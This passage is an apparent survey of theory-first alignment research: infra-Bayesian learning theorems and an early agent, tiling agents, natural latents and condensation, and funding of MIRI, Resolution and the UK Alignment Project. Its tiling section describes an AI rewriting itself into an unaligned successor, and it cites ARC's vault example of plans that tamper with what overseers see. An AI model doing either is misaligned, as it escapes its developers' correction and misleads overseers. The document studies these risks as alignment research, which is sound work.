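The infra-Bayesian agent takes the certain 0.45. A Bayesian has to choose a single probability. One who treats every value in the range as equally likely puts the chance of heads at 0.55 and bets on heads. Compared with taking the certain option, the Bayesian loses 0.05 on average if the true chance is 0.4 and gains 0.25 if it is 0.7.

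The answer depends on whether the agent assumes that the first coin's chance of heads can respond to its bet. If that chance is fixed, the agent can secretly toss a fair coin to choose between heads and tails and win half the time whatever the chance is, which is better than 0.45. In Kosoy and Pathak's setting, however, an imagined adversary picks the distribution after seeing the agent's action. The adversary would choose a 0.4 chance of heads against a bet on heads and a 0.7 chance of heads against a bet on tails, so tossing a fair coin would guarantee only a 0.35 chance of winning.

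An agent that follows this rule doesn't have to stay cautious forever, because it can hold several hypotheses and learn which are true. Suppose it also considers the hypothesis that the chance of heads is between 0.6 and 0.7, under which a bet on heads is worth at least 0.6. If that hypothesis is true, an agent with low regret has to average close to 0.6, so it must learn to bet on heads. Appel and Kosoy show that, in general, when several hypotheses are true, a low-regret agent gets about the highest payoff that any of them guarantees, or more. The agent needs a true description of the world that is informative enough to act on, but the description can be partial.

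### Theorems about learning

In the classical theory, researchers measure the difficulty of a learning problem with the decision-estimation coefficient, which is roughly the regret an agent may have to accept from hypotheses that its actions barely distinguish from its current beliefs. Appel and Kosoy define a version for sets of distributions. They prove that if this coefficient stays too large as the agent demands finer distinctions, no algorithm can keep regret below a fixed power of T with exponent less than 1. If the coefficient shrinks fast enough and the agent can make good forecasts, such an algorithm exists.

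The forecasts come from a simulated prediction market, an idea drawn partly from work on logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor that bets against the market whenever the market's forecast falls outside the set the hypothesis permits. Another bettor profits if the forecasts overestimate rewards. The algorithm sets prices so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. The forecasts therefore cannot stay far from a true hypothesis, because its bettor would keep winning until it owned more than all the wealth in the market.

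One of their theorems concerns an agent that repeats a task with S states, A actions and H steps, while an adversary has some freedom over what each action leads to. Over T attempts, its regret is at most about

H × √(S³ × A × T)

if one ignores constants and logarithmic factors. With ten states, five actions and ten steps, and a total reward of at most 1 per attempt, the agent would need about 100 million attempts before this guaranteed an average shortfall below 0.07. A robot in a kitchen faces vastly more than ten states. The bound is an upper limit, and real performance may be much better, but Appel and Kosoy also say that their algorithm is not computationally efficient. The theorem shows that the experience would be sufficient, without giving a practical way to use it.

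*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) applies a related idea to prediction. The learner may give several answers at once, and succeeds if one of them is right and the true hypothesis permits them all. Kosoy proves that for any set of hypotheses, the best possible number of mistakes over N predictions stays constant, grows like √N or grows like N, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### An algorithm that can run

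Kosoy and Pathak turned to the question of computing time in 2026. They study a repeated choice in which both the action and the outcome are points in a ball, and the reward depends on them linearly. A hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. For example, the equations might determine the sum of two prices and leave the difference between them to the adversary. Their learner works roughly like this:

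1. It keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, of the combinations of actions and average outcomes that it has reason to expect. At first this is very small.
2. It scores each action by its worst outcome, with a penalty that makes outcomes far outside the ellipsoid count for less, and picks the action with the best score. Since it has seen few bad outcomes at first, it is optimistic about actions it has not tried.
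3. It repeats that action and keeps a running average of the outcomes.
4. When the average gives strong enough evidence that the ellipsoid is too small, the learner enlarges it and chooses again.

The learner has to enlarge the ellipsoid only about log T times. An earlier version repeated each action a fixed number of times, and its regret grew like T^(2/3). The final version stops repeating an action as soon as the evidence is strong enough, and its regret grows like √T. Over a million rounds, this reduces regret from about 10,000 to about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found this improvement after they gave it their accumulated notes.

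The learner runs in polynomial time, but small changes can make the problem hard. If the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, the problem becomes NP-hard, so most computer scientists would expect it to have no efficient algorithm. This case is common because a simplex is the natural shape for probabilities over a finite list of outcomes. The problem is also hard if the actions form a general shape with flat faces, or if the equations are slightly more complicated. In these cases, finding the best action is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which finding that action is easy but learning is still hard.

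These hardness results concern the worst instances, so a method that usually works might still exist. But Kosoy's programme aims for guarantees, so it can't simply rely on typical cases being easier. Kosoy and Pathak call their theorem a small step.

### A first implementation

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian learning agent. It makes simple repeated choices, mostly between two options. In one test, the first option wins with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities can change at every step. The agent always takes the second option, even if the first keeps winning more often, because an adversary might be trying to lure it. The title's comparison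 is weaker than it sounds, because the Bayesian agents in this test were each certain of one extreme case. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that spread its belief evenly over the range would have made the same choice as theirs.

In another, more informative test, one option wins 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in a "risky" world the better option also has some chance of a reward of −1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that believed only 1% were had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the right prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 40, compared with 0.4 for a well-informed Bayesian. The infra-Bayesian agent's caution therefore protects it against a bad prior but considerably increases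 its regret when the danger is rare.

Aryal and colleagues also tried Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already guessed what the agent will do. A transparent box holds $1. An opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Taking both boxes always adds $1 to whatever the opaque box contains, but agents that take only the opaque box earn more on average if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. The infra-Bayesian agent took one box above that threshold and both below it. As in MIRI's prisoner's dilemma between two copies of a program, the agent's decision is linked to something it does not cause. But the agent was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the experiment tested its decision rule and not its ability to learn.

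### Tiling agents

An AI that can rewrite itself might replace an aligned design with an unaligned one. Researchers say a property tiles if an agent that has it would choose a successor that also has it when free to modify itself or build a successor. In MIRI's version of the problem, the agent had to prove that its successor was trustworthy, and Gödel's theorem was an obstacle to such a proof. An agent that works with probabilities can instead estimate whether the successor will do well.

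Sometimes the answer is easy. Suppose an agent can act now or leave the decision to a successor with the same goals, which will see more evidence first. If the successor updates its beliefs as the agent would, then by the agent's own estimate waiting cannot hurt:

E[ max over a of E(U | a, evidence) ] ≥ max over a of E(U | a)

Suppose a Bayesian agent thinks the chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.7. If it acts now, it bets on heads and expects to win 0.55. A successor that learns the true chance would bet on tails if it is 0.4 and heads if it is 0.7, and would win 0.65 on average.

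This argument requires the agent to regard the successor's beliefs as better than its own, as logical inductors regard their future beliefs. It also requires that nobody reacts to how the successor reasons, which fails in Newcomb's problem because the predictor does. An agent that considers only what its choice causes would take both boxes. But if it could rewrite itself before the prediction, it would want to become an agent that takes one box, so its way of making decisions does not tile.

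A rule that ranks plans only by their worst case can also fail to tile. In a variant of an urn problem that the economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous, a third of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Somebody draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins 1. If not, the agent is told that it is not yellow and bets on red or black, winning 1 if right. A plan to bet on black wins on every black or yellow ball, so it wins two thirds of the time whatever the proportions. A plan to bet on red might win only a third of the time, because there may be no yellow balls. So before the draw, the agent plans to bet on black.

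The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow. If it discards the yellow cases, the chance of red is at least a third, while the chance of black might be zero, so it switches to red. The agent could have predicted this switch beforehand and would have wanted to rewrite its later self.

Infra-Bayesian updating avoids the switch because the agent keeps a record of what it would have won in the cases it has ruled out. Let t be the share of black balls, so that the share of yellow is 2/3 − t. Then, for each possible t,

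- betting on red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − t) = 1 − t, which may be as low as 1/3;
- betting on black is worth t + (2/3 − t) = 2/3.

The agent sticks to black, as it planned. Aryal and colleagues use this kind of update in their agent and call it dynamically consistent because the agent's later choices agree with its earlier plan. This removes one reason for an agent to modify itself, though it may have others, such as a shortage of computing power or a mistake in its design.

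Demski is now the researcher most closely identified with tiling. Output is still small, with about four papers and posts by him and others in the year to November 2025. The work addresses a danger that no bound on a fixed learning algorithm covers, because the bound no longer applies once an AI has replaced the algorithm. But the conditions the work relies on are hard to check in a trained network, because developers cannot identify the network's goals by inspecting it or tell how it would judge a successor more capable than itself.

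### Dovetail and theorems about any agent

Dovetail's aim is broader and less exact than CORAL's. In *Our research agenda*, Dovetail describes its aim as helping to clear up researchers' confusions about AI and to establish a shared approach to agent foundations. One project is to formalise the arguments that AI threatens human survival. Dovetail accepts that conclusion but considers the existing arguments too imprecise to guide what people do about the threat.

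Another line of its work asks what a capable agent must be like inside, however it was built. In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that reliably achieves a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, in the sense that an observer could recover the model from the agent's choices. For example, a robot about to push a stiff door 100 times might choose between two goals, that the door opens more than r times or that it opens at most r times. When r is small, a competent robot picks the first goal. If it switches to the second at around r = 70, it is acting as if the door opens on about 70% of pushes.

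The original theorem covered deterministic agents in fully observable environments. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion* announces an extension by Santiago Cifuentes, a Dovetail fellow, to agents that act with some randomness and to environments they can only partly observe. Both changes bring the theorem closer to real AI systems, which usually choose their outputs with some randomness and never see the whole situation. A developer still could not use it to find out what the agent wants, or where in a network the model of the world is.

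### Whether the theories reach neural networks

Frontier AI systems are neural networks trained by gradient descent, which does not search through lists of hypotheses or enlarge ellipsoids, so theorems about infra-Bayesian learners do not directly apply to them. Aryal and colleagues' agent works because people wrote out its hypotheses in advance. Aryal and colleagues list function approximation, which would let a neural network represent those hypotheses, as an open problem. A critic could accept every theorem in this literature and still doubt that any will apply to the systems companies train.

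Kosoy replies first that precise concepts are needed. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Petillo introduces her agenda by observing that people argue about whether an AI has "goals" or "understanding" in terms too vague to settle the question, and presents theory as necessary for AI that stays safe and reliable at scale. Kosoy also expects her theory to help analyse how unaligned agents might become dangerous, which would be useful even if nobody built an infra-Bayesian AI. Dovetail similarly argues for formalising the arguments about risk.

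This is a good defence of the research as a way to understand the problem, but it supports the eventual guarantee less well, because somebody would still have to show that a trained network meets the theorem's assumptions. Theorems like the one Cifuentes extended partly avoid this difficulty because their assumptions are about what an agent can do, so they apply to any agent, including a neural network. So far, though, they have led to conclusions about competence but not about alignment.

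The other way to close the gap is to make the theoretical learners practical. Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm is progress of this kind, but it came six years after the first infra-Bayesianism sequence. It covers one special case, and closely related problems are intractable. AI help may speed up the next steps, as it did with their √T bound. Even then, a developer who wanted the guarantee might have to replace ordinary neural networks with a different kind of learner. Kosoy and Pathak require their learner to run in polynomial time, but that is much weaker than ARC's competitiveness requirement.

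## Independent researchers on shared concepts: natural latents and condensation

Kosoy's planned theorem would limit how far an AI can fall short of its user's goals. But people's goals concern things like diamonds, trees and other people, and an AI may divide the world into different concepts. An instruction in human terms might then match nothing inside the AI, or match something that usually accompanies what the person meant but later stops doing so. This is the ontology identification problem, which Soares and Fallenstein, and later ARC, had already encountered. John Wentworth and David Lorell, independent researchers funded by grants, are looking for conditions under which two minds must share a concept.

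Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, trace the difficulty to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's point that two theories can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures. In practice, though, they see a great deal of agreement. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things it could mean. Researchers find what look like human concepts inside neural networks, and can merge networks or graft part of one onto another. This is encouraging, but today's networks learned largely from people's writing and photographs. An AI that learned mainly from its own experiments might agree with us less, so Wentworth and Lorell want a guarantee of agreement.

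### Natural latents

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain its observations. Roughly, it is a natural latent if it captures all the information that two parts of the world share, and nothing else. In an example from an earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, Alice draws random green and purple lines and sends Bob only the green ones, and Bob adds purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent of the two pictures because anyone can read them off either picture, and someone who knows them learns nothing about Bob's purple lines from Alice's.

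Let X₁ and X₂ be the two observations and Λ the latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell require two things:

- **Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Given Λ, the observations are independent.
- **Redundancy:** H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε. Here H(Λ | X) is the average number of bits that someone who knows X still needs in order to know Λ. If ε is zero, either observation determines Λ completely.

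Most interesting cases are approximate. Suppose somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and let the two halves of the record be the observations. To someone who doesn't know the bias, the halves are related, because 300 heads in the first 500 flips suggest about 300 in the rest. To someone who knows that the chance of heads is 0.6, the first half reveals nothing about the second, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. Each half also gives an estimate of the bias, with a typical error of

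√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.02

so either half is enough to fix the bias to within about 0.02. If the record were only two flips long, the bias would still make them independent, but one flip would reveal hardly anything about it. The bias would then fail the redundancy condition badly.

The exact bias always fails this condition because it has infinitely many decimal places, and no finite record can determine them all. It therefore has to be rounded, but rounding to the nearest tenth leaves the halves slightly dependent, since a first half with unusually many heads still suggests a bias near the top of the rounded range. An earlier version of the theory, in *Natural Latents: The Math*, required only that the two observations give the same information about the latent. That requirement fits the coin example better, but it led to weaker guarantees about translation. In the post introducing the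 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell report a proof that a latent of the newer kind exists wherever one of the older kind does.

### When two agents must share a concept

Now let Alice and Bob be any two agents, such as a person and an AI. Wentworth and Lorell assume that:

1. Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂;
2. Alice's latent Λ_A makes X₁ and X₂ independent, and so does Bob's latent Λ_B.

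They prove that Alice can then be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

Bob's latent accounts for everything that connects the two observations, so it must contain any information that appears in both. Alice's natural latent can be worked out from either observation alone, so Bob's latent must contain it. For the converse, suppose Bob uses X₁ as his latent, which works because the observations are trivially independent given X₁. Alice's latent can be a function of his only if X₁ alone determines it. Bob could equally use X₂, so each observation alone must determine Alice's latent, which is the redundancy condition.

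The result survives small errors:

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Here ε_med is the number of bits that the observations still share given Bob's latent, and ε_red is the most bits that either observation leaves unknown about Alice's. Suppose Alice describes a batch of 1,000 coin flips only as "mostly heads" or "mostly tails", while Bob uses the coin's bias. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, a second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of doubt about Alice's description of the first, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The batches are exactly independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero, and Bob's concept determines Alice's to within about 0.12 bits. Alice's description is not a natural latent, because it doesn't make the batches independent, but the bound requires only that it be redundant.

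The theorem proves that a translation exists but doesn't provide one. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents, and the translation might also be very hard to compute.

The assumption about predictions is more restrictive. Alice and Bob need to agree only about the two observations, so the theorem could cover everyday things that people and an AI both predict well. But in ARC's vault example, people and the AI predict different footage when a plan involves tampering that no person would anticipate. The theorem therefore does not apply where people most need a translation.

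### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, has a similar aim. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with an information desk, where visitors bring one or more questions from a known list and clerks look up the answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk has to fetch every notebook with a tag that matches any of the visitor's questions. The only goal is for clerks to fetch as little text as possible, which favors a library where each piece of shared information has its own notebook with the right tags. Ordinary compression would make the whole library as short as possible, which might leave it a jumble that the clerk has to decode in full each time.

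*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Three words are then chosen, each from two equally likely words on that topic, such as "cat" and "dog". The topic is one bit of information, and each word choice adds one more. The table gives the number of bits a clerk has to read under three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | All three words |
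|---|---|---|---|
| Each word in its own notebook, with no topic notebook | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic notebook tagged with words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Topic notebook tagged with all three words | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Least possible | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Where a topic notebook is missing or wrongly tagged, the clerk reads the same bit more than once. In general, for any set of questions Q with answers X_Q,

score(Q) ≥ H(X_Q)

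The score adds up the information in every notebook the clerk fetches, leaving out anything a more widely shared notebook already supplies. A condensation is perfect if the two sides are equal for every Q.

In *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, Gillen and Chiang (2026) set out the conditions for a perfect condensation. Some independence conditions must hold, and each notebook's contents must be recoverable from any single answer it contributes to. For example, the word "cat" reveals that the topic is animals. Separate coin flips have no perfect condensation with the coin's bias as their shared notebook, because one flip doesn't reveal the bias. If two people each find a perfect condensation of the same answers, their concepts match in the sense that the combined contents of any notebook and all the more widely shared ones above it determine the contents of the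 corresponding notebooks in the other person's library, and vice versa.

A natural latent is a single variable that holds what a group of observations share. A condensation also has variables for what only some of them share and for the details specific to each. Gillen and Chiang prove that agreement on natural latents is a special case of agreement on condensations, in which one variable holds what all the observations share and each of the others holds the details of a single observation.

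An example with 36 points in a plane illustrates the extra structure. The points fall into four clusters, arranged in two groups of two. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones can reproduce the data perfectly, but it scores very badly on most small sets of points because retrieving them also requires retrieving a lot of irrelevant material. A model with separate variables for the groups, the cluster centres and the clusters' shape scores much better. It isn't perfect, because one point gives only a rough idea of where the centre of its cluster is.

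The two theories also have different philosophical motives. According to Demski, Eisenstat finds Wentworth's approach too objective, since it suggests there is one right way to represent the world. Eisenstat prefers to say that agents can share concepts without any one set of concepts being right. Demski observes that the mathematics of condensation doesn't reflect this preference, because it does pick out a correct set of latents when its conditions hold.

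### A test on small language models

Eisenstat's paper defines a good condensation but gives no method for finding one. Kirchner took features that standard tools extract from language models and calculated how well they score as notebooks. He ran 50,000 short passages through each model, recorded its internal state at the last word, and broke these states down in three ways. A sparse autoencoder finds a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the states vary most. He used random directions as a control. Kirchner then turned each feature into a yes-or-no concept and tagged it with the word positions it correlated with.

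On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score. Its score was best when each feature was active 15% of the time, the true rate for the planted concepts. On the openings of children's stories, the autoencoder again beat PCA, and PCA beat the random directions, both in a four-layer model and in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The autoencoder's top feature detected "once upon a time there was a".

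PCA won clearly on another task. The model's input was five random words followed by a repeat of the first, and the concept to find was which of 50 words had been repeated. Each method could use four yes-or-no concepts. The autoencoder's concepts each picked out a single word, such as "gym" or "pen", and were each on only 2% of the time, so together they carry about 0.6 bits. PCA's concepts were broad splits that were on about 20% of the time, so four can carry up to 2.9 bits. The score therefore measures how well a method's assumptions fit the data, and sparse autoencoders assume that concepts are rare yes-or-no facts.

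On random passages from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing each word separately. Kirchner thinks the cause may be his use of word positions as the "questions", since the third or eighth word of a random passage has no particular role. This choice doesn't follow from the theory, and he made about a dozen other choices, not all of which he considers principled.

He also points out that he did not test the agreement theorem. One test would be to train two autoencoders from different random starting points and check whether their best concepts match. His results support condensation as a way to compare interpretability tools, but without a test like this they are not evidence that well-condensed models share concepts.

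### Do real concepts meet the conditions?

The theorems are useful only if ordinary concepts come reasonably close to meeting their conditions. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that some pairs of observations have no natural latent, even approximately. Their clearest examples of natural latents come from physics, such as the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any moderately large region of the gas gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and the details of distant regions are nearly independent once the temperature is known.

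Condensation can fail even in simple cases. One example uses three facts about two fair coin tosses: the result of each toss and whether the results match. Any two of these facts determine the third, so together they contain two bits of information. But no single fact reveals anything about another, so a shared notebook can't contain anything that a reader could recover from one fact alone. Recording each fact in its own private notebook takes three bits, one more than necessary. Demski traces such failures to a quantity called interaction information, which can be negative, and concludes that a perfect condensation is sometimes impossible even approximately.

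Eisenstat has relaxed the conditions so that a concept need only be recoverable from a large enough set of observations, but in *Research directions in condensation* (2026) he doubts that many natural cases meet even this version. He considers a picture of a tree in which each observation is the colour of one point. Ideally, someone could work out the tree's overall shape from scattered points without seeing any particular branch. But if a branch is nearly as large as the tree, leaving it out makes the shape uncertain, and the information no longer separates neatly into "tree" and "branch". His worked example is a collection of biased dice in which each observation is the sum of two rolls, and he calls it somewhat artificial.

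He responds by looking for weaker kinds of agreement. Suppose two people summarise a random walk by recording its position at certain moments, then at moments in between, and so on, but they choose different moments. Their records don't correspond one to one, but each entry in one can be determined fairly well from a few entries in the other. He thinks theorems about this looser relation could cover many more cases, and he expects at least some progress.

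Wentworth and Lorell answer differently in *Natural Latents: The Concepts*. They grant that nearly every example in the post has subtleties that might break it, and invite readers to find a corrected latent that allows for them. A failure may just mean that somebody identified the shared information slightly wrongly. This is plausible for some concepts, but it does not show that a corrected latent always exists, or that it would match what people mean by the word. An AI that acted on a mismatched latent could depart from an instruction in just the unusual cases that worry alignment researchers. The concepts that matter most for alignment, such as harm and consent, probably resemble the branch more than the temperature of a gas.

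### From shared concepts to an aligned AI

Success would mean showing that the concepts people use in instructions meet the conditions, and having a reliable way to find their counterparts in a trained network. This standard is strict in some respects, because the guarantee covers every latent Bob could use under the stated assumptions, even one that people would find bizarre, and it holds before anyone trains him. The approach need not make the AI less competitive, since an ordinary network might already contain the right variables. Demski also suggests designing new kinds of models that resemble condensation, which might perform somewhat worse.

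Even then, developers would have solved only one part of alignment. They could identify the AI's concept of harm, but they would still have to decide what the AI should do about harm and train it to do that, because an AI can have an accurate concept of harm and still be indifferent to it.

Steven Byrnes approaches this remaining problem through neuroscience. He expects that powerful AI may come from a form of reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet and that resembles learning in the brain. Human social and moral instincts depend partly on innate circuits, and he wants to find out what those circuits are and how they work, so that people could give an AI something equivalent. He too has to connect two sets of concepts. A child learns what it means for a friend to be hurt, and the innate circuits somehow respond to this, even though genes cannot specify in advance which neurons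 will come to represent it. Byrnes's standard is to understand this mechanism before anyone builds such an AI, and good behaviour from current language models would not be a substitute. The work depends on neuroscience that does not exist yet, and its value for alignment depends heavily on whether powerful AI learns as brains do.

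## Money, posts and recognition compared with the earlier institutions

Byrnes receives funding from the Astera Institute, a private research foundation, and Wentworth and Lorell depend on grants. MIRI once employed a small team of theorists. Many people who do similar work now have neither a salary nor colleagues. But Resolution, only a few months old, has a larger grant than MIRI ever received.

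Theory-first research has gained a lot of money and government backing since MIRI's best years, but AI developers have so far adopted very little of the research.

### MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute

MIRI grew quickly in the late 2010s. MIRI (2018) put its ordinary running costs at $2.1 million for 2017 and $3.5 million for 2018. A year later, MIRI (2019) reported spending of around $6 million and budgeted $6.4 million to $7.4 million for 2020. It had 30 staff by then.

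MIRI's income varied much more than its spending. According to Intellispect, a website that summarises the tax filings of American nonprofits, MIRI took in $25.6 million and spent $6.8 million in 2021, then took in $1.9 million and spent $5.3 million in 2022, when it had 32 employees. Spending is a better guide than income to how much work an organisation can do, and MIRI's spending peaked at roughly $7 million a year. Agent foundations, no longer MIRI's top priority, received only part of this.

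MIRI parted with its theorists in 2024, but not because it had run out of money. MIRI (2023) had already announced that technical research was no longer its top priority. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* puts MIRI's 2024 spending at $6.51 million, almost as much as in 2021. MIRI's income of $1.53 million covered less than a quarter of that, but its $16.5 million in assets exceeded its $1.25 million in liabilities by more than twice the year's spending.

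MIRI's largest known backers were private. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, recommended a grant of $7,703,750 to MIRI in 2020, more than MIRI expected to spend that year. By July 2022 it had given MIRI over $14.7 million in total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller grant-maker, had given nearly $900,000.

The results of this funding are hard to judge from publications because MIRI kept some of its research secret. Demski writes that the secrecy left him feeling somewhat burned out. Researchers at MIRI assumed that something would happen if they found something good enough, but he never knew exactly what. He also thinks secrecy slowed the work considerably because outsiders could not respond to it, though some colleagues disagreed.

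FHI's finances are harder to compare because it was part of Oxford University and, unlike MIRI, did not file its own tax returns. After the Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, more offers of money would not have helped it much. MIRI's budget was close to its highest that year.

### Resolution's $160 million

When Resolution's founders announced the organisation in June 2026, they hoped to raise $100–150 million at first. They were also preparing to raise at least ten times as much if they could show that they could run many lines of research in parallel. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, then gave them a single grant of $160 million, which exceeded their first target.

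The grant would have paid for more than 23 years of MIRI's work at its 2021 rate of spending, and is about 11 times what the same funder had given MIRI by mid-2022. The difference in staff is smaller, with Resolution planning for 40 to 80 people compared with MIRI's 32.

Not all of this money will go to theorists. Resolution also runs experiments, and its founders expect most of their impact to come from automating research, which means paying for heavy AI use. It also needs good security, because AI companies may refuse to share their most capable models with an outside group that cannot protect them. Small groups would struggle to pay for this, which is one of the founders' main arguments for a single large organisation.

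The organisation's size may also harm the rest of the field. The founders admit that experienced researchers are scarce and that they may recruit people who would otherwise have started their own groups. They do not plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring. They say they will urge funders to support smaller organisations, and they may eventually pass on some of their own money.

### How many people do this work

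The best available count of researchers comes from the Shallow Review of technical AI safety, which Arb Research compiles every year. The 2025 edition covers the twelve months to the end of November 2025. The reviewers went through every alignment paper they could find on the main preprint server, all the posts on the Alignment Forum and a year of Twitter. They collected more than 2,000 links, kept about 700, and sorted those into research agendas. For most agendas, they estimated the number of full-time researchers.

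| Agenda | Full-time researchers | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda (Kosoy) | 3 | 6 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | 5–10 | 4 |
| Heuristic explanations (mainly ARC) | 1–10 | 5 |
| Natural abstractions, including condensation | 1–10 | 10 |
| Tiling agents | 1–10 | 4 |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | 10–100 | 5 |
| Reverse-engineering neural networks | 100–200 | 33 |

The first five agendas have between 11 and 43 people in total, or fewer if anyone is counted twice. Reverse engineering has at least twice as many, and perhaps 18 times as many. The reviewers also estimate that more than 500 people, mostly at AI companies, adjust models during training to improve their behaviour.

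These figures are rough. The reviewers call their work shallow because they are not specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry, and they used only public information. A range such as 10–100 is too wide to be very informative, and the reviewers give no figure for general agent foundations. A commenter from AE Studio, a company in the review, complained that three titles listed under its name did not exist and that a link to a supposed critique did not work. The commenter suspected a language model had invented them. The reviewers say they wrote the text themselves and have disclosed how they used language models. The complaint did not concern any of the theory entries, but it is a reason to be careful with the review's details.

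The reviewers counted blog posts alongside papers, so the output counts don't measure peer-reviewed work either. This matters most for small groups that publish much of their work on forums. Counting only journal and conference papers would understate these groups' productivity, but it would also show how little of their work has been refereed by people outside their own circle.

The size of one conference gives a rough idea of the size of agent foundations. In *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) invited applications for a five-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, the third of its kind, and planned for about 35 people. Some active researchers will have stayed away and some attendees will have been newcomers, but a conference for a field with hundreds of full-time researchers would probably be larger.

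The review also predates the largest recent change. If Resolution reaches the lower end of its staffing target and half its staff work on theory, it will employ about 20 theorists, possibly more than worked on asymptotic guarantees and heuristic explanations combined in 2025.

### The Alignment Project

The British government has become a major backer of alignment research, through UK AISI as well as ARIA. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, an international grant programme, in July 2025 with over £15 million. The total had risen to £27 million by the programme's first awards in 2026, which UK AISI reported in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of this, about a fifth. The other backers include ARIA, the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

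UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60, which is under 7.5% of all applications and nearly 60% of the shortlist. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average grant would be £450,000. The real average is probably lower, because UK AISI planned a second round.

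The winners work in mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. UK AISI describes three of the projects, and all have a substantial theoretical part:

- In LawZero's Scientist AI, one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible. A separate system keeps track of where information on the web came from and how far to trust it.
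- Dirk Bergemann at Yale, Stephen Morris at MIT and their colleagues apply the economics of incentives and information to AI. One of their questions is what an AI should remember. Designers can make an AI forget something on purpose, which gives them a way to shape its behaviour that they do not have with people.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford study a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. They will test whether developers could use it to steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions and towards more complex, aligned ones.

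Timaeus uses singular learning theory to predict which solution training will favour, while Silverstein and Ganguli want to change the training method to make that prediction easier. They plan to test the new method at a meaningful scale, which should show fairly soon whether the idea works in practice.

Professors with established careers in economics and physics are applying for money to work on alignment, and a government is paying them. MIRI seldom had this kind of recognition. But the programme has not adopted MIRI's or ARC's standards. UK AISI judged applications on their relevance, feasibility, originality, usefulness and the ability of the team. It did not ask applicants to show that a method would hold in the worst case, and sound experimental proposals could compete for the same money as theoretical ones.

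### What became of MIRI's theorists

The people who had done this work longest did not automatically benefit. In the discussion of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, one commenter said they had drafted an open letter against closing the agent foundations team. After talking to the team, the commenter decided its members would be better off with a home of their own, where they could set their own direction and raise their own money. Several people then tried to create such a home.

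The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers, but received only small amounts. One of its organisers later wrote that individuals would probably have to keep applying for money separately, and invited someone to turn AFFINE into a better institutional home or start a more structured organisation. Resolution's agent foundations team may now come closest to providing such a home, but Resolution has many other priorities.

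In August 2024, Demski said he had spent much of the first half of the year on the discussions that led to the closure, and then on job and grant applications. He had secured no funding, so he opened a page on Patreon, where supporters pledge monthly payments. He did not expect this to become his main income, though he would have preferred it to repeatedly justifying his work to grant-makers. A reader soon took the $500 tier, and another suggested adding a $10,000-a-month tier in case somebody wanted to pay a whole salary. Demski planned to continue his work on tiling agents because several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to carry on roughly as before.

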